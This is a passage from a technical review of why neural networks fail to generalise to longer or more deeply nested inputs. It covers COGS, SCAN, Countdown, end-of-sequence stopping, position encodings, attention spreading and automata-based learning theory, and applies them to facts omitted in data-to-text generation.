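In COGS, the sentence "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)

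where x_1 stands for the cat, x_2 for the smiling, and each number is the position of the word in the sentence, counting from zero. Kim and Linzen tested two kinds of deeper nesting. One adds clauses, as in the sentences about Emma and Noah. The other adds prepositional phrases, so that "the ball in the bottle on the table" becomes "the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor".

Almost every output was wrong, and a Transformer with five times as many parameters did no better overall. Even at three to five levels of this kind of nesting, which people can understand, the best network got 3% right. People also fail on some nested sentences, especially those with clauses embedded in the middle. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that researchers have attributed this to limits of memory, not ignorance of the rules, and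 that some failures of neural networks may have a similar explanation.

Deeper sentences also have longer formulas, and several results suggest that length was a large part of the problem. The few correct outputs all had depth 3 and at most 120 tokens, while the longest training output had 153. The Transformer got only 13% right on ordinary test sentences with outputs of more than 95 tokens, although sentences of the same depth appeared in training. In 90% of the failures on deeper sentences, the network ended the output too early.

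Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, separated depth from length. They joined existing training sentences and their formulas end to end and renumbered the variables. The new examples were longer but no more deeply nested. Adding 256 to 3,072 of them greatly improved accuracy on deeper sentences for both a recurrent network and a Transformer. The results were well above the best earlier scores in their comparison, 25% for clauses and 35% for prepositional phrases.

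So these networks could handle new depths once they had trained on long enough sequences. Part of the original problem was specific to COGS, which numbers variables by word position. A longer sentence needs numbers that never occurred in training, and the network has no useful representation of them. Kim and Linzen found that wrong numbers were the only mistake in 0.5% of the failures, but an unfamiliar number can also disrupt the rest of an output. Data-to-text generation has no such numbers, although it shares the problem of unfamiliar positions in a sequence.

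Anyone with only small WebNLG inputs could try the same remedy by joining two inputs and their texts. The model would then train on longer inputs and outputs, but it would not learn to express six facts about one person in two or three sentences, because the joined text would still present the facts in two separate groups.

A model can also have more trouble with new combinations (systematicity) than with greater depth (productivity). *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (2023) describes a specialised parser that was highly accurate on both kinds of deeper nesting in COGS. It did badly when a prepositional phrase modified the subject of a sentence. In the training set, such phrases modified only objects.

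### What pretraining and scale changed

Pretraining helped much more with new combinations of words than with greater depth. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, fine-tuned BART and T5 on COGS. According to figures Wu and colleagues quote from the paper, T5 got 97% right when a known word appeared in a known structure for the first time. On deeper nesting, T5 got 9% for prepositional phrases and 0% for clauses, and BART got 12% and 0%. Pretraining isn't essential for the new word combinations, since a well-tuned Transformer without it reached 95% on them.

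*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer et al., 2020) compared pretrained T5 models with a small T5 that had no pretraining. On SCAN, the pretrained models were consistently better on every split except the length split.

Results on SCAN don't always carry over to natural questions. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw et al., 2020) splits GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, into training and test sets of 440 examples each, based on the length of the database query that answers each question. A specialised parser beat T5 on SCAN's length split but did much worse than T5 on GeoQuery's. Combining T5 with a grammar-based parser improved on T5 alone for both artificial and natural data.

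Larger models didn't fix the problem through fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, compared three methods across a range of model sizes:

- Full fine-tuning generally gave no improvement as models grew, and sometimes made results worse. The scores were probably not flat because they had reached a ceiling.
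- Examples in the prompt could help larger models more, but the results were usually below those of smaller fine-tuned models. They also depended heavily on which examples the retrieval program chose.
- Prompt tuning, which trains a short series of vectors placed before the input and leaves the model's weights alone, improved more steadily with size. It sometimes beat full fine-tuning.

Qiu and colleagues found that larger models were better at the syntax of the output but could also overfit, especially after full fine-tuning. Xu and Wang's finding that larger models do better on large inputs may therefore not hold under full fine-tuning, because they used LoRA, which trains few parameters. But Qiu and colleagues studied semantic parsing with models from 2022 or earlier, and their tests cover new combinations as well as greater length.

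### Worked steps

When a task needs more steps, a model can write them down. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this on two tasks in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*. The first was parity, which means deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. They rephrased it as tracking a coin through a series of flips. The second was variable assignment, which means working out a variable's value at the end of a short program. For this task, the worked steps repeated the program with a comment after each line giving the current value.

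Pretrained models generalised to longer problems much better when the prompt contained a few examples with worked steps, even without fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues describe this as the model applying a template as many times as the input requires. Fine-tuning on the worked steps had different effects on the two tasks, parity and variable assignment. They suggest this is because the model already generalised well on parity before fine-tuning, but not on variable assignment.

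Training on short problems with worked steps doesn't guarantee success on longer ones. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) trained Transformers on parity with worked steps, using lengths from 10 to 40. Performance on longer inputs depended strongly on how the network represented positions.

A model needs this kind of help less with a set of facts, because describing one fact doesn't require the result of another. It could still benefit from listing the facts and ticking them off as it writes, which would let it handle them one at a time instead of all at once.

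### Countdown: training on three and four numbers, testing on five and six

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines how reinforcement learning affects length generalisation, using the Countdown task. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and has to reach the target using each number exactly once. For example, given 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

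Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers. A model wrote several answers to each puzzle. Each answer received a reward of 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 for a correct solution, and training made answers with higher rewards more likely. The puzzles covered all 114 patterns that a solution with three or four numbers can have, such as A × B + C. A sample of 10,000 puzzles from a widely used Countdown dataset had none for 18 of these patterns, and simple sums dominated.

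The test had ten puzzles for each of the 558 patterns with five numbers and one for each of the 3,494 patterns with six numbers. Each model tried every puzzle 32 times. The table shows each model's average share of correct answers and the share of puzzles it solved at least once.

| Numbers in the puzzle | Average, 1.5B | Average, 3B | Average, 7B | Solved at least once, 1.5B | Solved at least once, 3B | Solved at least once, 7B |
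|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (in training) | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 (in training) | 82% | 81% | 86% | 93% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 | 36% | 39% | 46% | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| 6 | 10% | 18% | 17% | 41% | 45% | 45% |

Before training, all three models averaged about 0% on puzzles with five and six numbers, so training on smaller puzzles taught them something that carried over. But Park and colleagues emphasise the share of puzzles solved at least once, which makes the results look better than the average success rate that a user who asks once should expect.

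The 1.5B model's successes are also uneven across puzzles. If it had a 10% chance of solving each six-number puzzle, it would have solved about 97% of them at least once in 32 tries. It solved 41%, so it solves some fairly often and most hardly ever.

Model size made little difference. The figures for the 7B model come from just before its training reward began to fall, while those for the smaller models come from the end of training. At the end of training, the 7B model averaged 35% on five numbers and 14% on six, no better than the 3B model. The results for six numbers also come from a single run of each model.

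The study doesn't separate the effect of puzzle size from the effect of training without large puzzles, because no model trained on five or six numbers. Larger puzzles are harder for any solver because there are more expressions to try, at most 2,304 with four numbers, about 67,000 with five and about 2.5 million with six. Describing a list of facts involves no such search, so these scores aren't an estimate of how well a model would handle larger lists.

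### Which Countdown solutions fail

Park and colleagues also looked at the shape of the solutions. The last operation in a four-number solution can combine two pairs (balanced) or combine one number with an expression made from the other three. They call the solution left-heavy if the three-number expression comes first and right-heavy if it comes last. For solutions whose last operation is a division, the table shows how often the model's answers of each shape were correct.

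| Shape | Example | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A + B) ÷ (C − D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | (A × B + C) ÷ D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

One right-heavy solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24. The model has to write "8 ÷" before the bracketed part that makes it a good start. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. To test this explanation, they had the 3B model write its answers as functions, such as div(add(1, 2), 3), so that the operation always came first. Left-heavy and right-heavy solutions were then about equally difficult, while balanced ones remained easier.

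The bottleneck is clearest in the smallest model. The 7B model answered 86% of right-heavy subtractions and 84% of left-heavy ones correctly. Results varied a lot between runs.

Park and colleagues' figures don't really support their conclusion that structure, not length, is the main source of difficulty. Going from four numbers to five lowered the 1.5B model's average accuracy by 46 points, while the difference between balanced and right-heavy divisions was 27 points. The two measures aren't the same, and part of the 46 points may come from larger puzzles having more awkward shapes, but size clearly matters a great deal too.

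The order of difficulty also depends on the training method. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B model on correct answers instead of with rewards, it mastered right-heavy four-number solutions first and balanced ones last. It solved 82% of four-number puzzles at least once but only 33% of five-number ones, compared with 94% and 68% after reinforcement learning. This was a single run, and the model had no useful worked steps to learn from, so it isn't a fair comparison of the methods. Still, the different order means that the lookahead bottleneck may not apply to models like those of Xu and Wang, which also learned from correct outputs.

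A separate experiment tested systematicity without changing the puzzle size. Training excluded A ÷ B + C and 14 related patterns. Before training, the 1.5B model used A ÷ B + C correctly in 127 of 10,240 attempts at puzzles that needed it. After training, it did so in 5,631. Some of the larger patterns remained very hard, and the model succeeded with (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D only 21 times.

In all three runs that trained the 1.5B model on three-number puzzles alone, the model learned to format its answers but not to solve the puzzles, so it had no ability to generalise. Training on four-number puzzles alone worked in all three runs. At least for this model, the smaller puzzles were not enough to learn the task from.

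### Longer sentences in artificial languages

In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025) created 96 artificial languages with the same vocabulary but different word orders. For each language, they trained small networks from scratch on 80,000 sentences of 3 to 8 words, then tested the networks on sentences of 9 to 10 words and of 11 to 20 words. They made the longest sentences mainly by joining shorter ones, with or without a conjunction, and otherwise by inserting one into another.

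The networks only had to predict the next word. They were scored by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, so lower is better. On short sentences, word order made almost no difference. The LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, had an average perplexity of 38 to 39 for every basic order of subject, verb and object. On the longest sentences, its perplexity ranged from 132 for subject–object–verb languages to 208 for verb–object–subject ones. A simpler recurrent network did better, ranging from 92 to 118.

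Both recurrent networks tended to generalise better to the longest sentences when the word order was common in real languages. The correlations between perplexity and how common an order is were moderate, at −0.33 and −0.43. For the Transformer, the correlation was clear on short sentences but weaker on longer ones.

The networks still followed much of the grammar despite the higher perplexity. On sentences of 9 to 10 words, they ranked the correct case marker above a wrong one in 97% to 98% of pairs, and the right type of verb above a wrong one in 77% to 85%. As in Countdown, though, no network was trained on the larger sizes, so it isn't clear how much of the rise in perplexity comes from the training limit.

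El-Naggar and colleagues also tested 500 sentences per language with one relative clause inside another. Common word orders had no clear advantage on these sentences. The researchers report only the correlations, not the perplexities, so the results can't show whether nesting was harder than joining.

Two inputs with the same number of items can therefore differ a lot in difficulty because of how the items are arranged, even when arrangement makes no difference at sizes seen in training. In data-to-text generation, someone similarly has to choose the order in which to write out the facts, and an order that works well for three facts may not be the best for seven.

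## Experiments on the causes: stopping, output length and position

A model trained on inputs of at most three facts might omit some when given six because it ends the text too early, tends to write short texts, handles unfamiliar input positions badly, or spreads its attention over too many items. These causes lead to different predictions. Researchers have run experiments on all four, mostly with small networks and on tasks other than data-to-text.

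### Stopping

A language model ends a text by generating an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, or end marker. This token is in the model's vocabulary, so the model computes a probability for it at every step, as it does for every other token. Every training text has this token after its last word, so the model learns when to produce it. In data-to-text generation, it should do so when the text has covered every fact. But if no training text has more than about 30 words, the number of words so far also predicts the end well, and nothing in training discourages the model from relying on the word count.

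In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues trained networks with and without the end-of-sequence token. A network trained without it never stops, so they cut its outputs at the correct length. They also tested the networks trained with the token while blocking it, and cut those outputs at the correct length too. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were exactly correct on SCAN, a task of translating commands into actions, when the correct output was longer than any in training.

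| Longest output in training | Network | Ordinary | End token blocked at test time | Trained without end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | LSTM | 16 | 18 | 61 |
| 22 | Transformer | 0 | 53 | 58 |
| 26 | LSTM | 61 | 71 | 83 |
| 26 | Transformer | 0 | 76 | 82 |
| 33 | LSTM | 45 | 74 | 99 |
| 33 | Transformer | 0 | 77 | 100 |

The Transformer had mostly learned the right actions and failed because it stopped too early. Blocking the end token hardly helped the LSTM trained on outputs of up to 22 actions, but leaving the token out of training raised its score from 16% to 61%. So learning to predict the end had also made the LSTM's other predictions worse.

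To find the reason, Newman and colleagues examined the LSTM's hidden state, the running summary it keeps of the sequence. Once the end token became the most likely next token, the hidden state stopped changing much. If the network had to continue past that point, it tended to repeat the last action or produce unrelated ones. In a simpler task, closing brackets of two types, the hidden states of LSTMs trained with the end token depended more on position in the sequence. On sequences ten times longer than in training, these LSTMs put clearly more probability on the correct bracket than on the other type in 60% to 68% of cases, compared with 86% to 98% for LSTMs trained without the token.

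The results were weaker on natural language. Newman and colleagues trained a Transformer to translate German into English sentences of at most 15 tokens, and it scored 5.2 BLEU on longer ones. Blocking the end token and cutting each output at the best-scoring length raised this to 10.4, and leaving the token out of training raised it to 11.7. On short sentences, blocking added less than a point, so most of the gain on long ones came from fixing the early stops. But the translations were still poor, and across different length limits, training without the token was not consistently better than blocking it.

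If a model trained on at most three facts leaves facts out only because it stops too early, forcing it to continue should make it state the missing ones. If it repeats itself or invents something instead, it also has a problem with content. Newman and colleagues suggest that a better stopping rule might be based on which parts of the input the model has already covered. This would suit data-to-text generation, where the parts are easy to count.

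### Output length

A model can also leave things out while composing a sentence, so that the text ends naturally at a familiar length. Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, tested whether Transformers learn to do this. They trained small Transformers to edit strings of 11 to 15 zeros and ones. The model trained to copy got every new string of that length right, but none of the strings of 16 to 20 characters and only 63% of those with at most 10. The model trained to reverse strings scored 84% within the training range and 0% on either side of it. Short strings aren't inherently harder, so greater length can't explain the failures on them.

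They then trained separate English–Czech translation models on Czech sentences of 1 to 10 tokens, 11 to 20, and so on up to 71 to 80. Each model did best on sentences of about the length it had trained on. Models trained on short sentences produced short translations even of long sentences. The model trained on the longest sentences produced translations up to ten times too long when the correct translation was very short.

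In one test sentence, a company does not collect its mail and closed its official headquarters in Žižkov more than six years ago. The model trained on the shortest sentences translated this as "The company does not gather mail and closed official headquarters", leaving out the place and the time. The output is still a fluent, complete sentence, much like T5's texts about ajoblanco and Agra Airport. The model trained on sentences of 51 to 60 tokens included everything and then repeated most of it.

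Variš and Bojar checked that length itself was responsible by joining short sentence pairs end to end until the Czech side had 51 to 60 tokens. Models trained on joined examples made from sentences of 11 to 20 or 21 to 30 tokens did about as well on long sentences as a model trained on real long ones. The model whose examples were made from sentences of at most 10 tokens did clearly worse, perhaps because none of those examples required connecting words more than 10 tokens apart. This suggests that joining one-fact WebNLG inputs might not help much.

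These models had no pretraining, but two other experiments suggest that broader earlier training doesn't prevent the habit. Variš and Bojar took a translation model trained on sentences of all lengths and fine-tuned it on a single range of lengths. It got worse at other lengths, especially longer ones.

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, a pretrained model with 9 billion parameters, on about 180,000 chat examples. They first removed all outputs longer than a limit of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words, and after training they asked for articles of up to 4,000 words.

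| Longest output in fine-tuning (words) | Share of the data kept | Longest output at test time (words) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 72% | about 600 |
| 1,000 | 98% | about 900 |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | about 1,800 |

The model's outputs stopped growing near the fine-tuning limit, even though its pretraining included much longer texts and the prompts stated the required length. The test used only eight instructions, but the pattern was very regular. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 words added only about 2% to the data, some 3,400 examples, and doubled the longest output. A fairly small share of long examples may therefore be enough to make outputs longer, which matters when deciding whether to add a few large inputs to a dataset of small ones.

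Image captioning offers a closer parallel to omitted facts. Pantazopoulos, Suglia and Eshghi (2022), in *Combine to Describe*, held out the 5,000 images with the longest human captions and trained a captioning model on the rest. Human captions had about 32% more nouns for the held-out images than for the others. The model's captions had only 2% more nouns and averaged 9.6 words, compared with 9.4 for the other images. Further training with rewards raised the average for the held-out images only to 9.7. No model in this experiment was trained on images with long captions, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall comes from the training limit. Captioning models may describe complicated images too briefly even without that limit.

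Models can also learn to stop too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) cites evidence that models fine-tuned on long image captions often keep writing after they have described everything.

If this explanation is correct, a model trained on inputs with at most three facts should produce outputs that stop getting longer near the length of the longest training texts, however many facts the input has. A model trained only on large inputs should repeat itself or invent facts when given one or two.

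The number of words in the output may matter more than the number of facts. This could explain why the Llama model stated six attributes of Browns Cambridge but only three of the facts about Elliot See. E2E values are often one or two words long, so six may fit into a text not much longer than those in training. Two examples can't establish this, but it could be tested on the full set of outputs.

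### Position

A Transformer combines information from different tokens through attention. For each token it computes a vector called a query, compares it with a vector for every available token, called a key, and gets a score for each pair. Higher scores mean more weight. To make the scores depend on word order, models use one of several position encodings:

- An absolute encoding adds a vector to each token according to its place in the sequence. GPT-2 and BART learn a separate vector for each of about a thousand places.
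- A relative encoding makes the score depend on the distance between two tokens. T5 learns a number for each range of distances and adds it to the score, and all distances beyond a limit share the same number.
- A rotary encoding, used in Llama and Mistral, turns each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. At 0.1 radians per position, it turns tokens 7 and 10 by 0.7 and 1.0. The difference of 0.3 is the same as for tokens 47 and 50, so the score depends only on distance. Real models use many angles at once, some much smaller than this.
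- Some decoder-only models have no position encoding. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones, and the network can use this to work out positions.

A learned absolute encoding has useful vectors only for positions that occur in training. Suppose someone trains a model from scratch on inputs of at most three triples, with eight tokens per triple. These inputs use positions 0 to 23. An input of seven triples reaches position 55, so more than half its tokens would get vectors that were never used in training.

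Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, prove that learned vectors for positions not seen in training stay at their random starting values or, with a common form of regularisation, shrink towards zero. They also trained a very small network on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token just before the last one. With a learned absolute encoding, accuracy was perfect within the training range and about 7% beyond it, compared with 5% for guessing. With a rotary encoding, accuracy was still 83% at 48 tokens.

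#### Earlier comparisons of encodings

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, argued that absolute positions were the main cause of the stopping problem on SCAN. When the longest training output had 27 actions, switching from absolute to relative position encoding raised a Transformer's accuracy on longer outputs from 30% to 100%, even though the model still had to predict the end token. With a training limit of 22 actions, the switch raised accuracy only from 0% to 20%, because many test commands also contained unfamiliar combinations.

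Stopping and position aren't separate causes on SCAN, because a network given absolute positions can easily learn to stop at a particular one. But this can't be the whole explanation for data-to-text generation, because T5 uses relative positions and still wrote short texts with missing facts when its training inputs had at most two facts.

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained decoder-only Transformers with 107 million parameters from scratch on ten synthetic tasks. Most tasks had problems of length up to 20 in training and up to 40 in testing. Models with no positional encoding did best overall on the longer problems, followed by those with T5's relative encoding. Models with rotary or absolute encodings did poorly.

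The ranking seems to matter much less after pretraining. In a preliminary test, Kazemnejad and colleagues took three models of about a billion parameters, pretrained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and fine-tuned them on the same tasks. One model used a rotary encoding, one used no encoding, and one used ALiBi, which lowers attention scores steadily with distance. All three performed identically, which the researchers attribute to pretraining on sequences much longer than the test problems. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) notes that absolute encodings ranked poorly because the training covered only the early positions, whereas standard language model training covers them all.

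Rotary encodings can also fail far beyond the pretraining length. The slowest rotations may not complete a full turn within the training length, so longer sequences produce angles not seen in training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained a 345-million-parameter model on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and asked it to find a planted piece of information. Its accuracy was 100% at 8,000 tokens and 0% at 16,000. Slowing the rotations to bring the angles back into range raised accuracy at 16,000 tokens to 99% without retraining. The adjustment also made attention slightly sharper, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the angles.

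#### Unfamiliar distances

Longer inputs also increase the distance between a fact and the words that describe it. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) tested the effect of distance separately from that of unfamiliar positions. They kept every sequence at 256 tokens and trained small Transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. At test time, they changed only the delay.

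All the models did well at the trained delays. At other delays, models with no position encoding did best and models with a rotary encoding did worst, even though every position and rotation angle had occurred in training. A model can therefore learn to retrieve information at particular distances and fail at others. Training on a wider range of delays helped, but the benefit grew more slowly than the range.

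These results come from the best of five runs, and the advantage of using no encoding disappeared in smaller models. Nevermann and Gros say that pretrained models still need to be tested.

If either position explanation is right, errors in data-to-text generation should depend on the number of tokens rather than the number of facts. A model trained on at most three facts should then fail on three facts with very long names and do better on seven facts with short names. If unfamiliar distances are the cause, the model should also most often omit the facts farthest from where they would appear in the text.

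#### How long to train

Training for longer can make a model rely more on familiar positions. Hu and colleagues trained a model with no position encoding and measured how well a second network could read each token's position from the model's internal state. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, positions became easier to read, and average accuracy rose from 82% to 89% at the training length but fell from 42% to 1% at 128,000 tokens. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that longer training eventually hurts performance on longer sequences, and that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly reduces the problem.

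On COGS, the task of translating sentences into logical formulas, Csordás and colleagues found that turning off early stopping in the original code raised the Transformer's accuracy on the generalisation test from 35% to 65%. The harm from early stopping would not have been visible in the ordinary validation score, which was already close to 100%.

### Attention spread over more items

Attention turns scores into weights with the softmax function. The weight on item i is

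a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

where s_i is its score and the sum runs over all items. Every item adds something to the denominator, so adding items lowers the weight on each of the others. Suppose one token is relevant and all the others have the same lower score. The table shows the weight on the relevant token for two sizes of lead, again with eight tokens per triple.

| Tokens | Weight with a lead of 4 | Weight with a lead of 6 |
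|---|---|---|
| 24 (three triples) | 70% | 95% |
| 56 (seven triples) | 50% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 29% |

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that in a standard Transformer the attention weight on every item must approach zero as the input grows. They also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused on the right item at those sizes, but its attention became more and more even as they doubled the number of items. In two of Google's Gemma models, the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores averaged just under 6 on a file of about 4,000 tokens, so the leads in the table are plausible for a fairly focused part of a model.

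A model can still answer correctly when the weight on the right token falls. In the copying task of Singh and colleagues, their fitted curve for the rotary encoding gives the right token a weight of 87% at 16 tokens and 54% at 48. Accuracy at 48 tokens was still 83%, because the right token usually had more influence on the answer than any other token.

#### Tests that change the attention

One way to test this explanation is to keep attention focused and see whether performance recovers. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replaced softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, and let the model adjust the function's sharpness to the input's length. On a task of looking up values in a list, a model trained on 64 tokens got 95% right at 65,000 tokens, better than the softmax versions. They point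 out that such a function can also ignore too much when many tokens are relevant.

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes a simpler change, multiplying the attention scores by a constant, c, times the logarithm of the number of items, n. If the relevant item's original score is higher than each of the others by m, the exponential of its scaled score is n^(cm) times as large as each of theirs. With cm = 1, the relevant item keeps about half the weight however many items there are. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) argues that the spreading of attention causes failures to find the right document among very many, and tests the same remedy.

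Hu and colleagues studied a model that used a modified rotary encoding without the slow rotations. As the input grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model's attention spread from the equivalent of about 85 equally weighted tokens to about 1,200. At 32,000 tokens, it found a single planted item 75% of the time, but only 4% of the time when the input also contained similar items. They then sharpened its attention without retraining it, multiplying the queries by a factor that rises to about 1.14 at 32,000 tokens. This roughly halved the change in spread and largely restored accuracy on both tasks, which is good evidence that spreading causes some failures.

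The spread of attention doesn't cause all of the failures on long inputs. Two other models in the study select a fixed number of blocks of text to attend to, and in both the spread hardly changed with length. At 32,000 tokens, one found the single planted item every time and the other only 25% of the time. The weaker model rarely ranked the right block first, so it often attended to the wrong text.

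Going from three triples to seven adds very few tokens compared with these tests. Spreading also affects any model given a larger input, whatever it trained on, so it is a better explanation for the size effect than for the gap. However, training on large inputs might teach a model to focus more sharply.

### Which causes fit the omissions in data-to-text

Untrained positions are an unlikely cause when the model is pretrained. Seven triples fit easily within the thousand or so positions for which GPT-2 and BART have trained vectors. GPT-2-large had by far the largest gap in Xu and Wang's test, but BART-large also uses learned absolute positions and didn't have this problem. Fine-tuning on small inputs may still teach a model to look for facts only at certain positions or distances. The padding tests on counting tasks are some evidence against this, since adding many tokens to each item made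 little difference, but those models were prompted rather than fine-tuned.

The evidence best fits the explanation that the models learned to write short texts. After training on inputs of at most two facts, T5 wrote barely more than one sentence per text. The experiment with GLM-4-9B shows that fine-tuning can have this effect even on a model whose pretraining included long texts. The success of random splitting is also consistent with this explanation, because each group of facts needs only a short text, but it is equally consistent with models failing to keep track of facts when given too many.

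The habit can't explain every error. Even after training on every input size, T5-large left out facts from a third of its texts about five triples. The false price range that the Llama model added to its description of Clowns made the text longer.

Nobody appears to have tested stopping and output length directly on a data-to-text model trained only on small inputs. Xu and Wang's released training sets for N = 3 would make this fairly easy. Researchers could fine-tune the same model on the Invisible and Visible sets, then have each version describe the 99 WebNLG test inputs with six or seven triples twice, once normally and once with the end token blocked until the text is as long as the shortest human one. They would then count the omissions and hallucinations. If blocking the token removes most of the Invisible-trained version's extra omissions without adding false statements, early stopping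 is their main cause.

If it doesn't, further training could test whether a habit of writing short texts causes the model to leave out facts. WebNLG has an average of 2.7 human texts per input, so researchers could train one version on the longest text for each small input and another on the shortest. Both would see the same facts at the same input positions. If the version trained on longer texts leaves out fewer facts from large inputs, output length matters. The lengths may not differ enough to show a clear effect. In that case, someone would have to write longer texts for the same facts.

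Researchers could test whether position is a cause by changing only the test inputs. They could replace the names in three-fact inputs with longer ones until the inputs have as many tokens as typical seven-fact inputs. If the model still states all three facts, the extra tokens and greater distances probably do not explain why it fails on seven.

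## What theory says about the training size needed

If every input in a training set has at most four facts and every text states all of them, the rules "mention every fact" and "mention the first four facts" both fit the data perfectly. Their outputs first differ when an input has five facts, so no number of smaller examples can show which rule is right. A model that describes five facts correctly must have learned "mention every fact" for some other reason, such as its architecture, training procedure or pretraining.

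Raising the threshold to ten rules out "the first four" but not "the first ten", and for any finite training set, some rule of this kind fits. To prove that a given training size is enough, theorists therefore have to limit which rules are possible, usually by limiting how complicated a rule can be.

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, define the length complexity of a set of rules as the smallest length L such that any two different rules in the set disagree on at least one input of length L or less. They prove that no algorithm can learn every rule in the set from shorter inputs, because at least two rules agree on all of those inputs and the algorithm will get one of them wrong. They also prove that inputs up to length L are enough if the algorithm sees all of them with their correct outputs and picks the simplest rule that fits.

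This threshold applies to the whole set of rules, and a particular rule may have a much lower one. "Mention every fact" is simpler than "mention the first four facts", so an algorithm that picks the simplest rule would find it from small inputs. The same algorithm would wrongly pick "mention every fact" if the true rule were "mention the first four facts".

### Two automata that agree on short strings

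The classical version of this problem concerns finite automata. An automaton has a fixed number of states, processes a string one symbol at a time, and changes state according to each symbol. Its yes-or-no answer depends on the state it ends in.

Suppose each symbol stands for one fact, and the answer is yes if the text should mention the latest fact and no otherwise. The rule "mention every fact" needs only one state, in which the answer is always yes. The rule "mention the first four facts" needs six states, for zero, one, two, three, four, and five or more facts so far. The answer is no only in the last state.

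*Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) gives the general bound that if two automata with m and n states agree on every string up to length m + n − 2, they agree on all strings. Here the bound is 1 + 6 − 2 = 5, the length at which the two automata first differ.

*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) contains a proof, which amounts to sorting the states of both automata into groups:

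1. Put states with the same answer together. This gives two groups, one with the "five or more" state and one with the other six.
2. Separate states that lead to different groups after one more symbol. The "four" state leads to "five or more", so it gets its own group.
3. Repeat. The next rounds separate "three", "two", "one" and finally "zero", the starting state of the six-state automaton.

After five rounds, the two starting states are in different groups, so a string of length five distinguishes the automata. In general, each round either creates a new group or changes nothing, and after a round that changes nothing, no later round changes anything. The m + n states start in at least two groups, so at most m + n − 2 rounds can create a new group.

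Running the two automata side by side and tracking both states gives a weaker bound of mn − 1. For example, suppose one automaton has two states that alternate between yes and no, and the other has three that cycle through yes, no and yes. After zero to three symbols, the first answers yes, no, yes, no, and the second answers yes, no, yes, yes. They first differ at length 3, which is 2 + 3 − 2, while the weaker bound is 5. Demaine and colleagues note that m + n − 2 is the best possible general bound.

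Chen and colleagues conclude that all strings up to length 2c − 2 are enough to learn the true rule if it has at most c states. For six states, that length is 10. The length bound grows slowly, but the number of strings required can be very large. There are 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols with a two-symbol alphabet, and more than 10^20 with a hundred-symbol alphabet. Finding the smallest automaton that fits the data is also computationally hard.

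Chen and colleagues prove that no formula like 2c − 2 exists for context-free grammars, which can describe nesting to any depth. A finite threshold exists for grammars of any given complexity, but no computer program can calculate a length that is sure to be enough. If one could, a program could compare the strings of any two grammars up to that length to decide whether they produce the same strings, and mathematicians have proved that no program can decide this for every pair.

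### From RASP-L to C-RASP

To get similar results for Transformers, researchers needed a way to describe what a Transformer can do on inputs of any length. RASP is a programming language designed for this, with operations that match the computations in a Transformer's layers. RASP-L is a version that strictly limits how a program can use positions. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues conjectured that Transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve. Their experiments supported the conjecture, but they did not prove it. RASP-L also lacked a complete formal definition, which made it hard to prove that a given task has no RASP-L program.

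In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues used a more precisely defined language, C-RASP. Its programs work mainly by counting. At each position, a program can check the current token, count how many positions so far meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no results.

For example, suppose an input has the symbol F before each fact, and the output has the symbol M after each fact it has stated. This program decides when to stop writing:

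- given = number of F symbols so far
- stated = number of M symbols so far
- stop = (given ≤ stated)

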